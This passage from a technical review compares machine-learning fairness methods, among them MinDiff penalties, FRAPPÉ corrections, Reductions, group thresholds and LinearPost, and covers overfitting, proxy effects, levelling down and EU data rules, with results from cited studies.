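Face recognition gave clearer evidence of overfitting. A penalty on the difference in loss between men and women improved fairness on the training photographs but left the gap on new photographs almost unchanged. A different method forces the network to separate women's faces from one another more widely. It reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 to 1.4 points on validation photographs of people from the training set, but increased it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people the network had never trained on.

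### Retraining only the last layer

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) reproduced the failure on CelebA in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* and found a remedy that takes little compute. When they trained a whole network with an equalized odds penalty, the gap was 0.000 on the training images and 0.499 on the test images.

Their remedy is to train a network normally, then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer from scratch with the penalty. For the retraining, they use a balanced set of 6,276 images, with equal numbers of blond women, blond men, other women and other men. For a two-class task, the last layer of their network has only about a thousand parameters, so it cannot easily memorise the images.

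| What they trained with the penalty | Test accuracy | Test gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.914 | 0.499 |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 0.901 | 0.153 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 0.892 | 0.107 |
| Last layer, balanced data, no penalty | 0.908 | 0.207 |

Much of the improvement came from the balanced data and the frozen layers, which gave a gap of 0.207 without the penalty. Adding the penalty halved the remaining gap but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

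The method works only if the frozen layers already contain the information that the last layer needs. To check this, Mao and colleagues cut the hair out of the photographs, put it on a plain grey background, and retrained the last layer of an ordinary network on 428 of these pictures. Before retraining, the network was only 27% accurate for its worst-served group on the original photographs. With the new last layer, it was 86% accurate for the worst-served group on the hair pictures. The frozen layers already contained the information needed to recognise blond hair on men, but the original last layer had not been using it.

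### When few people have group labels

A network can overfit a penalty without being huge. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that on COMPAS, ordinary training and three fairness penalties all gave larger gaps on new people than on the training data. The difference was greatest when training data was scarce.

MinDiff can run into this problem even when a company has plenty of data, because only some of its records may include the sensitive attribute. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) tested MinDiff on Adult with group labels for only 0.1% of the training records. That is a few dozen people, perhaps ten of them women with low incomes, who are the only women counted in the false positive rate. TensorFlow's guide to MinDiff suggests 5,000 examples in each group.

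In this case the network can close the gap among a few dozen people without fitting every label in the dataset. The prediction loss is averaged over all the records, so adjusting those few scores hardly changes it. The gap among those people soon vanished, while the gap on the test data kept growing during training.

Early stopping helps less here because the same stopping point has to suit both parts of the loss. If training stops before the network memorises the few dozen people, the network may not yet predict income well. Even with the best stopping point, MinDiff did no better than a naive method that keeps an ordinary model's decision with some probability and otherwise gives the person the favourable outcome.

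The problem seems to begin when the share of records with group labels is somewhere below 10%. Lowy and colleagues had earlier tested penalties with group labels for 10% of the records and, as Ţifrea's team notes, saw no catastrophic loss of performance.

### FRAPPÉ: a small correction to a fixed model

Ţifrea and colleagues propose training an ordinary model first and leaving it unchanged. They then train a second, much smaller model T, which adds a correction to the first model's log-odds:

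corrected log-odds = original log-odds + T(features)

For example, an applicant with log-odds of 0.4 has a score of 0.60. A correction of −0.6 lowers the log-odds to −0.2 and the score to 0.45, which changes the decision at a threshold of 0.5. Unlike a separate threshold for each group, the correction depends on the person's features and does not require the sensitive attribute at decision time.

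To train T, they minimise

average distance between corrected and original scores + λ × penalty

The penalty can be MinDiff or any other fairness penalty. The distance replaces the prediction loss, so this stage needs true labels only if the penalty uses them. For classifiers, the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

It may seem risky to stay close to the original model's scores instead of the true labels. But for a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, the two objectives are equivalent. The simplest case is linear regression, where for any choice of weights

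average squared error = original model's average squared error + average squared difference between the two models' predictions

The first term on the right is fixed, so minimising the distance from the original model is the same as minimising the error. Adding λ × penalty to both sides does not change this.

The general proof is short. For these models, the average prediction loss has the form F(θ) − θ·G, where θ stands for the weights and G is an average computed from the data. The original weights θ₀ minimise this loss, so its slope there is zero, which means that the slope of F at θ₀ equals G. The distance in the theorem is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which F(θ) exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from θ₀:

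F(θ) − F(θ₀) − G·(θ − θ₀)

This is the prediction loss, F(θ) − θ·G, plus terms that do not depend on θ, so the two objectives have the same best weights at every λ and the same tradeoff curve.

The proof does not cover neural networks, but the experiments gave similar results. On Adult, COMPAS and two datasets of school students, the corrections closely matched the tradeoff curves of the original penalties. This held for demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds, even when the original model was a network with three hidden layers and the correction was linear.

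With group labels for 0.1% of the Adult dataset, the correction did far better than ordinary MinDiff. Both reached small gaps, but only the correction kept prediction error low. It still did better when Ţifrea and colleagues used early stopping only for MinDiff.

They credit this to separating the two stages, which lets an engineer control overfitting in each independently. The equivalence theorem suggests that separation alone does not explain this, since in logistic regression the two objectives have the same solution however few group labels there are. The size of the correction probably matters too. In this experiment the correction had one hidden layer of 64 units. The network trained with MinDiff had three layers of 128, so it had far more capacity to memorise a few dozen people.

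Tracing a tradeoff curve is also much faster, because the engineer trains the large model once and then trains only a correction for each λ. On Adult, running eight values of λ ten times each took a total of 85.4 minutes with ordinary MinDiff and 11.7 minutes with corrections, including the time to train the original model. For a penalty based on kernel density estimation, the times were 113.4 and 14.8 minutes.

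The method can also correct models that have no gradient, such as random forests, which ordinary MinDiff cannot train. The team compared it on random forests with FairProjection, a strong post-processing method that transforms each group's scores separately. The method could reduce the equalized odds gap by a further 53% on Adult and 37% on COMPAS, with little extra error.

A correction that does not need the sensitive attribute can still depend on it. On the Adult dataset, the size of the correction was strongly correlated with sex. Among people of the same sex, it was also correlated with marital status and relationship, which help to predict income.

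### Large pretrained models

Many engineers now fine-tune large pretrained models, often on small datasets. FairCLIP, proposed by Luo and colleagues in 2024, adds a penalty while fine-tuning CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, on 7,000 eye scans paired with clinical notes. The penalty is the Sinkhorn distance (an approximation to the Wasserstein distance) between each group's match scores and those of the whole batch. Luo and colleagues reported that it made glaucoma diagnosis both fairer and more accurate.

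Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, could not confirm this. They found that the original code differed from the published method and chose its best model using the test data. When they chose the model on validation data instead, the penalty made the distances much smaller but did not improve fairness. These are their results for race, averaged over three runs:

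| | Ordinary fine-tuning | FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, Asian patients | 4,782 | 29 |
| Distance, Black patients | 12,182 | 31 |
| Distance, white patients | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| Demographic parity gap (points) | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Equalized odds gap (points) | 12.1 | 14.9 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The gaps vary so much between runs that the apparent increase may be due to chance, but they show no sign of improvement. Rewriting the code to match the published method did not reliably improve them either.

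A likely cause of this result is that the penalty compares the wrong scores. It acts on how well each scan matches that patient's own clinical note, but the model makes a diagnosis by comparing the scan with two fixed phrases, "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma". Scans from two groups can therefore match their notes equally well and still get very different diagnoses. Overfitting cannot explain the result, because Bakker and colleagues measured the distances on test data.

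Bakker and colleagues also replaced the Sinkhorn distance with MMD, but the distances between groups hardly changed, even with penalty weights of 200 and 500. This may be due to tuning, because they chose the settings by AUC alone, which favours settings where the penalty has little effect, and ended up with very small learning rates for both versions. The test therefore doesn't show that MMD would fail in a well-tuned model.

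Generative models show a similar mismatch between training and evaluation. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) reports that balancing training losses across groups while fine-tuning image generators and language models did not reliably make output quality more equal. Minimising the highest group loss worked most consistently, though the improvement was smaller for text than for images. The same approach had not helped Cherepanova and colleagues on chest X-rays.

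A fairness term does seem to work in a large model when it is part of pretraining. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model for tabular data that was pretrained with an adversarial term that removes information about the sensitive attribute. Across ten real tasks, a weight of 25 on this term gave by far the smallest gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds, but lower accuracy than a weight of 0.7 or no fairness term. The term may still have had an effect because this pretraining draws on a stream of sampled tasks, which gives the model less opportunity to memorise one fixed set of labels.

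## Do penalties beat constraints and post-processing?

The two main alternatives to a penalty are constrained training and post-processing. Constrained training sets a limit on the gap between groups and searches for a model that meets it. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its decisions. For tabular data, the evidence favours post-processing when the lender knows each applicant's group at the time of the decision. When the group is unknown at that point, as it was for the Google systems MinDiff was developed for, there are few direct comparisons and no clear winner.

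### Reductions: a fairness limit as reweighted training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn a fairness limit into a series of ordinary training runs on reweighted data. Suppose two groups are equally large and the lender approves too many people in group A. A wrong decision costs 1, as usual, but the program also adds 0.2 to the cost of every approval in group A and subtracts 0.2 in group B:

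| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 0.2 | 1 | approve | 0.8 |
| Group A, would default | 1.2 | 0 | refuse | 1.2 |
| Group B, would repay | −0.2 | 1 | approve | 1.2 |
| Group B, would default | 0.8 | 0 | refuse | 0.8 |

The decision with the lower loss becomes the label, and the difference between the two losses becomes the weight. If the added loss for approving someone in group A rises above 1, refusal has the lower loss even for members who would repay, and the program flips their labels.

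After each training run, the program updates the penalty based on the gap between groups in the model's decisions, much as Barthakur and Chamon's method updates its multiplier, and then trains again. The final classifier keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each applicant. This kind of mixture fills in the non-convex parts of the trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness.

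This method, usually called Reductions, avoids one weakness of penalties because it measures decisions instead of scores. Moving the scores closer together doesn't help unless decisions change, and the weight on the fairness limit keeps rising until they do. The method also works with models that have no gradient, such as random forests. Defrance and colleagues note that the underlying algorithm needs only the standard training and prediction functions and doesn't need group labels. But on a network that fits every training label, a limit on equalized odds would have as little effect as MinDiff does.

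The theoretical guarantee is weak for any practical number of rounds. For two groups under demographic parity, the bound that Agarwal and colleagues prove allows up to 26 million rounds to reach a modest goal on the training data, with error within 2 points of the best possible and approval rates within about 10 points of the overall rate. This is a worst case, and far fewer rounds seem to be enough in practice.

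A simpler version tries a grid of weights on the fairness constraints and keeps the single model with the best tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. This is close to training with a penalty, since the weight plays the role of λ. It is practical for two groups, where demographic parity needs only one weight. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

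Agarwal and colleagues tested Reductions on Adult, COMPAS, the Dutch census data and a bar exam dataset, using logistic regression and boosted trees (models made of many small decision trees). Within statistical error, Reductions matched or beat group thresholds and two methods that change the training data. Group thresholds cut the gap to almost zero, but sometimes made more errors than Reductions did at a similar gap.

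### Separate thresholds for each group

Reweighting and group thresholds are closely related. For an applicant from group A who repays with probability p, the surcharge of 0.2 makes the expected loss (1 − p) + 0.2 for approving and p for refusing, so approving has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.6. In group B the cut-off is 0.4. If the model's scores are the true probabilities, the lender can apply these two cut-offs instead of retraining, which can only help when the scores are imperfect.

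Thresholds alone are enough for demographic parity or equality of opportunity, but equalized odds requires two rates to match at once. In the lender example, the model approves 90% of good payers and 20% of defaulters in group A, and 75% and 10% in group B. If a lower threshold would raise group B's rates to 85% and 25%, applying it to a random two-thirds of the group would give 82% and 20%, which matches group A's false positive rate.

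Group A's good payers still do better, at 90%. To match the rates exactly, the lender could ignore the scores of a random 12% of group A and approve a fifth of those people by lottery. That lowers the approval rate for good payers to 82% and leaves the rate for defaulters at 20%. Few lenders would want to do this, and allowing a small gap between the groups' rates can make it unnecessary. In one example plotted in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), a tolerance of 5 points removes the need for randomness.

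### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to group thresholds in two ways. Researchers usually ran thresholds at exact parity but let rival methods keep a small gap, which reduces accuracy less. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, ran Reductions with tolerances of up to 0.1. Researchers also started from different base models, so a method could look better only because its underlying model was more accurate.

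Cruz and Hardt fix the first problem by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the most accurate thresholds for any chosen tolerance. Solving it takes a few seconds here. For the second problem, they introduce unprocessing, which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses new group thresholds purely for accuracy.

Suppose a fairness-trained model is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.05, and an ordinary model is 83% accurate with a gap of 0.30. Neither model is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy only to 81%, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's. Cruz and Hardt would then expect the ordinary model, with thresholds set to give a gap of 0.05, to be more accurate than the fair one.

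They trained 11,000 models to test this, 1,000 in each of 11 scenarios. The data came from five of Ding and colleagues' census tasks and a survey of medical spending, with race as the sensitive attribute. They combined four kinds of model with five fairness methods, including both versions of Reductions, and tried 50 random configurations of each combination. In each scenario they picked the model that was most accurate after unprocessing, ignoring fairness, and then varied its group thresholds.

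The resulting curve matched or dominated all the other models in all 11 scenarios, within 95% confidence intervals. It also required much less computation. The main version of Reductions took about ten times as long as training an ordinary boosted-tree model, and sometimes longer.

This is strong evidence for tabular data, but it has several limits:

- Neither MinDiff nor the prejudice remover was among the five methods, so the result applies to them only by analogy.
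- The selected model was not always an ordinary one. On three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, it came from a fairness method. Thresholds still gave the best curve, but in those cases fairness training may have improved the scores.
- Some scenarios were easy. With only two racial groups, the selected models for employment and moving house had gaps below 0.01 before any correction.
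- There were no images or text. Thresholds work well when the scores are close to the true probabilities, which boosted trees can achieve on large tables. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that other researchers have constructed cases where post-processing a poor model is far from optimal.

The main objection to group thresholds, the method that performed best, is that they require knowing everyone's group at prediction time, while Reductions and MinDiff do not. A system like the one Beutel and colleagues studied therefore cannot use group thresholds.

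### Thresholds when the group is unknown

Post-processing can still work if a second model predicts the group. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, call their version LinearPost. For demographic parity, each applicant gets a weighted average of the group thresholds:

threshold = P(group A | features) × t_A + P(group B | features) × t_B

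With thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for the other group, someone with a 70% chance of being in group A faces a threshold of 0.54, and someone with a 90% chance faces 0.58. Two people with the same score of 0.55 can therefore get different decisions because one is judged more likely to belong to group A. The method deliberately uses the same proxies that make deleting the sensitive attribute ineffective.

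This rule gives the best possible accuracy if both models output the true probabilities. For equalized odds, the second model must predict each combination of group and label. A linear program then finds the thresholds, or the equivalent adjustments when there are more than two classes. This step needs no labelled data.

Errors in predicting group membership can leave a gap, especially for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population and the predicted probabilities of belonging to it are off by 2 percentage points on average. The worst-case bound then allows an extra gap of 2 × 0.02 / 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

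The group model doesn't have to be right about individuals. Suppose it gives 100 people with the same score a 70% chance of being in group A, and 70 of them really are. Approving all 100 adds 70 approvals to group A and 30 to group B, as the method assumed. Xian and Zhao prove that the method reaches the intended gap if this kind of calibration holds at every combination of score and predicted group. In their experiments, calibrating the predictions often reduced the gap or improved accuracy, though not consistently. Giving the models the real sensitive attribute reduced the gap in most cases.

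Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with Reductions and adversarial training on Adult, COMPAS, ACS Income and a collection of biographies labelled with 28 occupations. The two in-processing methods were sometimes more accurate, but in most cases they could not reduce the gap between groups as much as LinearPost. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the difficulty of the training. They ran Reductions for 50 rounds, the default in AIF360, and it still took longer than any other method.

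The in-processing methods also had more training data, which may account for some of their advantage in accuracy. LinearPost needs separate records for its second stage, so on Adult and COMPAS its base model trained on half as many records as they did.

### MinDiff against Reductions and LinearPost

Xian and colleagues compared MinDiff, Reductions and LinearPost in 2025. They wanted to build fair classifiers from closed language models, where users can see the probabilities of answers but not the internal workings. For each person in the Adult dataset, they asked the model whether the person's income was above $50,000. They then asked for the person's sex twice, once assuming a high income and once assuming a low one. From the answers, they calculated the probability of each of the four combinations of sex and income, and used each fairness method to train a small classifier on those four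 numbers.

They used Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. The five datasets were Adult, ACS Income, COMPAS, the biographies and Civil Comments. For comparison, they also trained the classifiers on the open models' internal representations and, for the three tabular datasets, on the original features.

To summarise each tradeoff curve as one number, they measured the area under it:

AUTC = ∫₀ᵛ (v − u)(T(u) − b) du / ∫₀ᵛ (v − u)(1 − b) du

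Here T(u) is the method's accuracy at a gap of u, and b is the accuracy of the constant classifier. The program sets any negative value of T(u) − b to zero. The cut-off v is the gap of the most accurate classifier trained on language-model features. The factor v − u gives more weight to accuracy at small gaps. Straight lines join the measured points, and the curve always starts at the constant classifier.

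For demographic parity on Adult, b is about 0.76 and v is about 0.18. With these values, a method that produces only an ordinary model, with 85% accuracy and a gap of 0.18, scores 0.125. If it also produces a model with 84% accuracy and a gap of 0.09, the score rises to 0.20. A model with 85% accuracy and no gap would score only 0.375, because the maximum of 1 requires perfect accuracy.

The measure is convenient for comparing dozens of curves, but it hides some of their faults. The straight line from the constant classifier credits a method with small gaps that none of its own models reached. The measure also discards dominated models, so a ragged curve can score as well as a smooth one.

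The fairness methods generally did better than mixing an ordinary model with the constant classifier. The paper mainly discusses which features work best and does not rank the three methods. It discusses MinDiff individually only once, for Civil Comments with internal representations, where MinDiff's models were accurate but had a poor tradeoff at small gaps. The team added the factor v − u because a plain area would have rewarded that accuracy. MinDiff is therefore competitive on that dataset only if a fairly large gap is acceptable.

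The set-up may also have put MinDiff at a disadvantage. On Adult and COMPAS, Xian and colleagues trained it on 2,000 records in batches of 512 for five passes, or about 20 updates. They also computed the kernel on both class probabilities instead of one score. For two classes, that doubles the squared distance, so a width of 0.1 is equivalent to about 0.07 on a single score. Prost and colleagues had found that accuracy on Adult dropped sharply at widths below 0.1. The penalty might do better with longer training and a wider kernel.

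The experiment gives clearer evidence that group information usually helps. When Xian and colleagues removed the language model's predictions of the group, the scores fell in nearly all cases. COMPAS was an exception, probably because the predictions of race were poor, with a balanced accuracy of 66% where guessing gives 50%. On the biographies, the predicted occupations alone identified the person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 88%, so asking the model to predict it added little.

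### Prompting, training or correcting a language model

Asking a language model to be fair is easier than using any of these methods. Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, using the Civil Comments data and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. They built one toxicity classifier by asking the model a yes-or-no question about each comment, and another by training logistic regression on the model's last layer.

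Both classifiers wrongly flagged harmless comments about Muslims and Jews more often than those about Christians. These are the false positive rates relative to comments about Christians:

| Comments about | Yes-or-no question | Logistic regression on the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jews | 1.48 | 1.71 |

Atwood and colleagues added three increasingly specific requests for fairness to the prompt, the last of which named the group concerned. False positive rates for both groups stayed about 40% above the rate for Christians. Fairness between groups depends on rates over many comments, but the model processes one comment at a time, so it can do little with such a request. A prompt also has no adjustable setting like λ. However, the team tried only a few handwritten prompts and suggests that more capable models may respond better.

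For the classifier built on the last layer, MinDiff generally gave a better tradeoff than FRAPPÉ, which adds a small correction to a fixed model. Both used the same MMD penalty. In theory, FRAPPÉ and ordinary training have identical tradeoff curves for logistic regression if the correction is linear in the same features. The difference therefore probably comes from the form of the correction or how well each method was tuned, not from a general advantage of in-processing.

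The yes-or-no question involves no training, so MinDiff could not be used with it. FRAPPÉ could be used, and it reduced the disparity with little loss of performance. A correction trained for the smaller version of PaLM 2 also helped the larger one, but with a greater loss of performance.

### Which method suits which situation

| | MinDiff | Reductions | Group thresholds | LinearPost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
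| Requires retraining the model | yes | yes | no | no |
| Requires the group at prediction time | no | no | yes | no, but needs a model that predicts it |
| Training runs | one for each λ | often dozens for each limit | one | one or two |
| Can aim for a stated gap | only by trial and error | yes | yes | yes |

An engineer who knows the groups at prediction time, and may use them, should start with an accurate model and set a separate decision threshold for each group. This takes little computing and leaves the original model intact. It is also the most direct way to meet a stated limit on the gap between groups, since the engineer can set the thresholds on data the model was not trained on. Cruz and Hardt found that models trained to meet a fairness limit varied widely in how well they met it.

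If the group is unknown at prediction time, the choice depends mainly on access to the model. With a closed model, the realistic options are LinearPost and FRAPPÉ. LinearPost is better for meeting a stated limit on the gap between groups if other features predict the group well, or at least give calibrated probabilities for it. Reductions suits an engineer who can retrain a small model many times and whose company accepts decisions that are partly random. Retraining a large network dozens of times usually takes too much compute.

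MinDiff makes most sense when a company is going to train or fine-tune a network anyway, has thousands of examples with group labels, and wants to deploy one ordinary model. It also has an advantage if the threshold is likely to change after deployment, because matched score distributions do not depend on the threshold. Xian and Zhao point out that LinearPost has to recompute its adjustments whenever the threshold changes.

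## How is parity reached, and who bears the cost?

A model trained with MinDiff can close a gap between groups without being given anyone's group at the time of the decision. It can give less weight to features that differ between the groups. It can also use those features as proxies, raising the scores of people who resemble the worse-off group. Because proxies are imperfect, some members of that group can lose out while some people outside it gain.

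### Hiring by hair length

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, illustrate this with made-up hiring records for 2,000 people. The men have 11 years of experience on average and the women have 5. Employers in the records hired on experience alone, and a candidate with 10.2 years had an even chance. By these rules about 54% of the men and 15% of the women get a job. The records also include hair length, which is longer for women on average and had no effect on hiring. (The printed formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, which must be a slip.)

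The team trained a classifier with the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues, using sex in training but not as an input. The women's hiring rate rose to 105% of the men's because the classifier had learned to favour long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men whom employers would have turned down.

Separate thresholds for men and women would avoid this. An employer who wanted to hire half of each group could take men with more than about 11 years of experience and women with more than about 5. Hair would not affect the decision, and nobody would lose a job to a less experienced person of the same sex.

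Separate thresholds are also at least as accurate as any other rule with the same acceptance rate in each group, if the scores are the true probabilities. If a model accepts someone with a 0.45 probability of being a good hire and rejects someone of the same sex with a probability of 0.60, swapping the two decisions leaves the group's acceptance rate unchanged and raises the expected number of correct decisions by 2 × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.30. Once no such swap remains, the model accepts everyone above some threshold in each group. A model that is not given the group can match this result only if its other features are informative enough about group membership.

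### Tests on real records

Lipton and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the team created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "reject". A model trained to predict sex from the other features did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.59 rather than 0.5.

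The covariance limit raised the women's admission rate from 71.4% of the men's to 77.6%, but could not raise it further. It turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them for women. Group thresholds raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a further loss of less than one point of accuracy.

The women who lost out had features more typical of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) explains that such a model favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in male-dominated fields, such as machine learning. A measure meant to help women therefore leaves a woman who wants to study machine learning worse off.

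On five public datasets, the team measured the lower group's rate of positive decisions as a percentage of the other's. Accuracy is in brackets, and the thresholds in the last column match the accuracy of the covariance limit:

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Covariance limit | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 31% (0.85) | 29% (0.85) | 53% |
| Bank marketing | 82% (0.89) | 102% (0.89) | 100% |
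| Credit card default | 88% (0.82) | 85% (0.74) | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% (0.87) | 69% (0.86) | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% (0.80) | 84% (0.79) | 100% |

These results exaggerate how much leaving out the group hurts performance. On Adult and the credit card data, the covariance limit made the ratio slightly worse, and on the credit card data the model's accuracy fell below the 78% of a constant classifier. The covariance limit is such a loose relaxation that it would do badly even with the group as an input. A better penalty should come closer to the thresholds, though the swap argument still limits how close it can get.

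Using different thresholds for different groups raises a moral problem, because two equally qualified people from different groups can get different decisions. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that strict parity often requires such differences. A model that relies on proxies has the same problem, and can also treat equally qualified members of the same group differently.

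### Networks that work out the group for themselves

Photographs reveal a person's sex much more reliably than application forms do. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CelebA with a penalty on the squared difference in mean scores. They tried 72 pairings of a label with a sensitive attribute, such as "smiling" with "young", and twelve penalty weights for each. They then froze each network and trained a logistic regression to predict the sensitive attribute from its last layer.

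These predictions tended to get better as λ rose in 71 of the 72 pairings, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. They should have got worse if the penalty worked by removing information about the attribute. When the label was "attractive" and the attribute was sex, accuracy rose by more than eight points, to 98%.

A network could contain this information without using it, so the team ran a second test. They trained a network with two outputs, f for the label and g for the group, and added them together:

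F = f + a₁g + a₂

Suppose g is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the network outputs yes when F is above zero. With a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 0.4, a man needs an f above 0.6 and a woman needs an f above −0.4, so each sex has its own threshold. Because f and g are both weighted sums of the same last-layer values, an engineer can merge them into one output. The merged network then has the same structure as an ordinary network, which doesn't reveal the separate thresholds.

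For the "attractive" label, Lohaus and colleagues chose a₁ and a₂ to imitate the decisions of a penalised network. The imitation agreed with that network about as often as a second penalised network trained from a different random start. They then replaced each person's g with the median value for the other sex. This changed about 30% of decisions in the imitation of the fairest network, compared with about 7% when they retrained a network from a new random start.

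This is good evidence that the penalised network was applying something close to a separate threshold for each sex, although the team made the swap in the imitation, not in the network itself. The effect was much weaker for "smiling", where the penalty had only reduced the gap from 0.15 to 0.10. The team did not test MinDiff, and they do not expect the same result from methods that remove group information from the last layer.

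The two-output network was also easier to control. For all eight labels, it produced a model that cut the parity gap by 80%, while the penalty did so for only one.

### When separate thresholds are not an option

US employers cannot switch to group thresholds on employment tests. A 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to remedy past disadvantage.

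Legal scholars disagree about whether a penalty avoids this problem. Lohaus and colleagues report that Kroll and colleagues consider it safer to build fairness into training than to adjust scores afterwards. Bent argues that using race in training together with a fairness constraint already shows an intent to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues think the answer depends on the system. US courts can infer unlawful treatment when similar people systematically get different results, and the swap test offers evidence of that. An employer could reply that the original labels were biased, so people with equal scores were not really similar. Lohaus and colleagues cite no ruling on a penalised classifier.

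Other companies do not know which groups most of their users belong to, so a penalty may be their best method. They can still use their labelled records to check who in each group received a different decision, and whether the people who lost out were well qualified.

### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the better-off group gets worse service. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down when it doesn't help the other group. Reallocating a fixed number of jobs is different, because a job that one person loses goes to someone else.

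Suppose a hospital screens two groups for cancer, each with 1,000 patients who have the disease:

| Model | Detected, group A | Detected, group B | Gap | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 400 |
| B improves | 90% | 90% | 0 | 200 |
| Both meet halfway | 80% | 80% | 0 | 400 |
| A gets worse | 70% | 70% | 0 | 600 |
| Both get worse | 60% | 60% | 0 | 800 |

A penalty on this gap is zero for the last four models, even though the worst of them misses four times as many cancers as the best. Near the ordinary model, lowering group A's detection rate by one point reduces the penalty exactly as much as raising group B's by one point.

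The prediction loss does differ between these models, but it is often lower with some levelling down. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups have such predictions. Suppose that moving a group's detection rate by d points reduces accuracy by d² units. Raising group B's rate by 20 points would reduce accuracy by 400 units, while raising it by 10 and lowering group A's by 10 would reduce accuracy by only 200, so training would lead to the midpoint. The hospital would miss as many cancers as before, but 100 more in group A and 100 fewer in group B.

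Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit, on Adult. The example uses the Reductions method. For each of three fairness criteria, the higher group's rate fell while the lower group's rate rose. The size of the gap alone would not show that either group's rate had fallen.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) compared several published fairness methods for large vision networks on CelebA, including a penalty on the gap in error rates. Averaged over 13 labels, each of these methods lowered accuracy for both men and women. The gap shrank because the better-served group usually lost more accuracy. Increasing the penalty weight narrowed the gap but also lowered the worse-served group's accuracy.

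In medicine, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) similarly reports that raising the penalty weight in three fairness methods did not improve any performance measure for any group. Enforcing the fairness criteria reduced performance for all protected groups.

### Helping the worse-off group directly

Removing the absolute value from a gap penalty, as Nakamoto and colleagues did for kidney failure, does not prevent levelling down, because the penalty still gives less weight to white patients who develop the disease. An engineer needs a penalty that no group's loss can reduce, such as each group's shortfall below a fixed target:

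penalty = max(0, 0.90 − rate of A) + max(0, 0.90 − rate of B)

In the screening example, this penalty is 0.20 for the ordinary model. It falls to zero if group B improves, stays at 0.20 if the groups meet halfway, and rises to 0.40 if group A gets worse and to 0.60 if both groups get worse. Training with this penalty still requires a surrogate, which has the usual problems.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar rule, which they call a minimum rate constraint. The hospital might require a model to detect at least 90% of cancers in every group. It could often meet this requirement by lowering one shared threshold, which raises detection in both groups and does not require knowing anyone's group. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. Without a limit on those, a model could meet any minimum detection rate by flagging every patient.

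A minimum also allows gaps between groups that all meet it. If the hospital detects 98% of cancers in one group and 90% in the other, it meets the requirement but might still fail a legal test that compares the groups. And a minimum makes sense only for a rate that benefits people. Requiring a lender to approve half of every group could leave some borrowers with loans they cannot repay.

Lipton and colleagues consider another safeguard, a "do no harm" rule that preserves every acceptance the ordinary model gave to members of the disadvantaged group. This rule would have protected the five women in the admissions test. It does not protect the advantaged group, and enforcing it exactly requires knowing each applicant's group.

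Better data can help where a penalty fails. Zietlow and colleagues divided images into four groups by sex and by whether the label was positive. They repeatedly checked which group their network performed worst on in held-out images, and generated synthetic training images for that group. Averaged over 32 labels, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Generating images without targeting a group left the worst group's accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.8%.

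Focusing training on the worst-served group does not always help it. On chest X-rays, GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, did not significantly improve that group's results. Zietlow and colleagues recommend collecting more real data for the worst-served group and judging models by that group's error, which would expose levelling down.

### Sensitive data under EU law

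All these methods need group labels for at least some records, and EU data protection law restricts the collection of many such labels. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the restricted "special categories", which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company does not need a special exception to compare men with women, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

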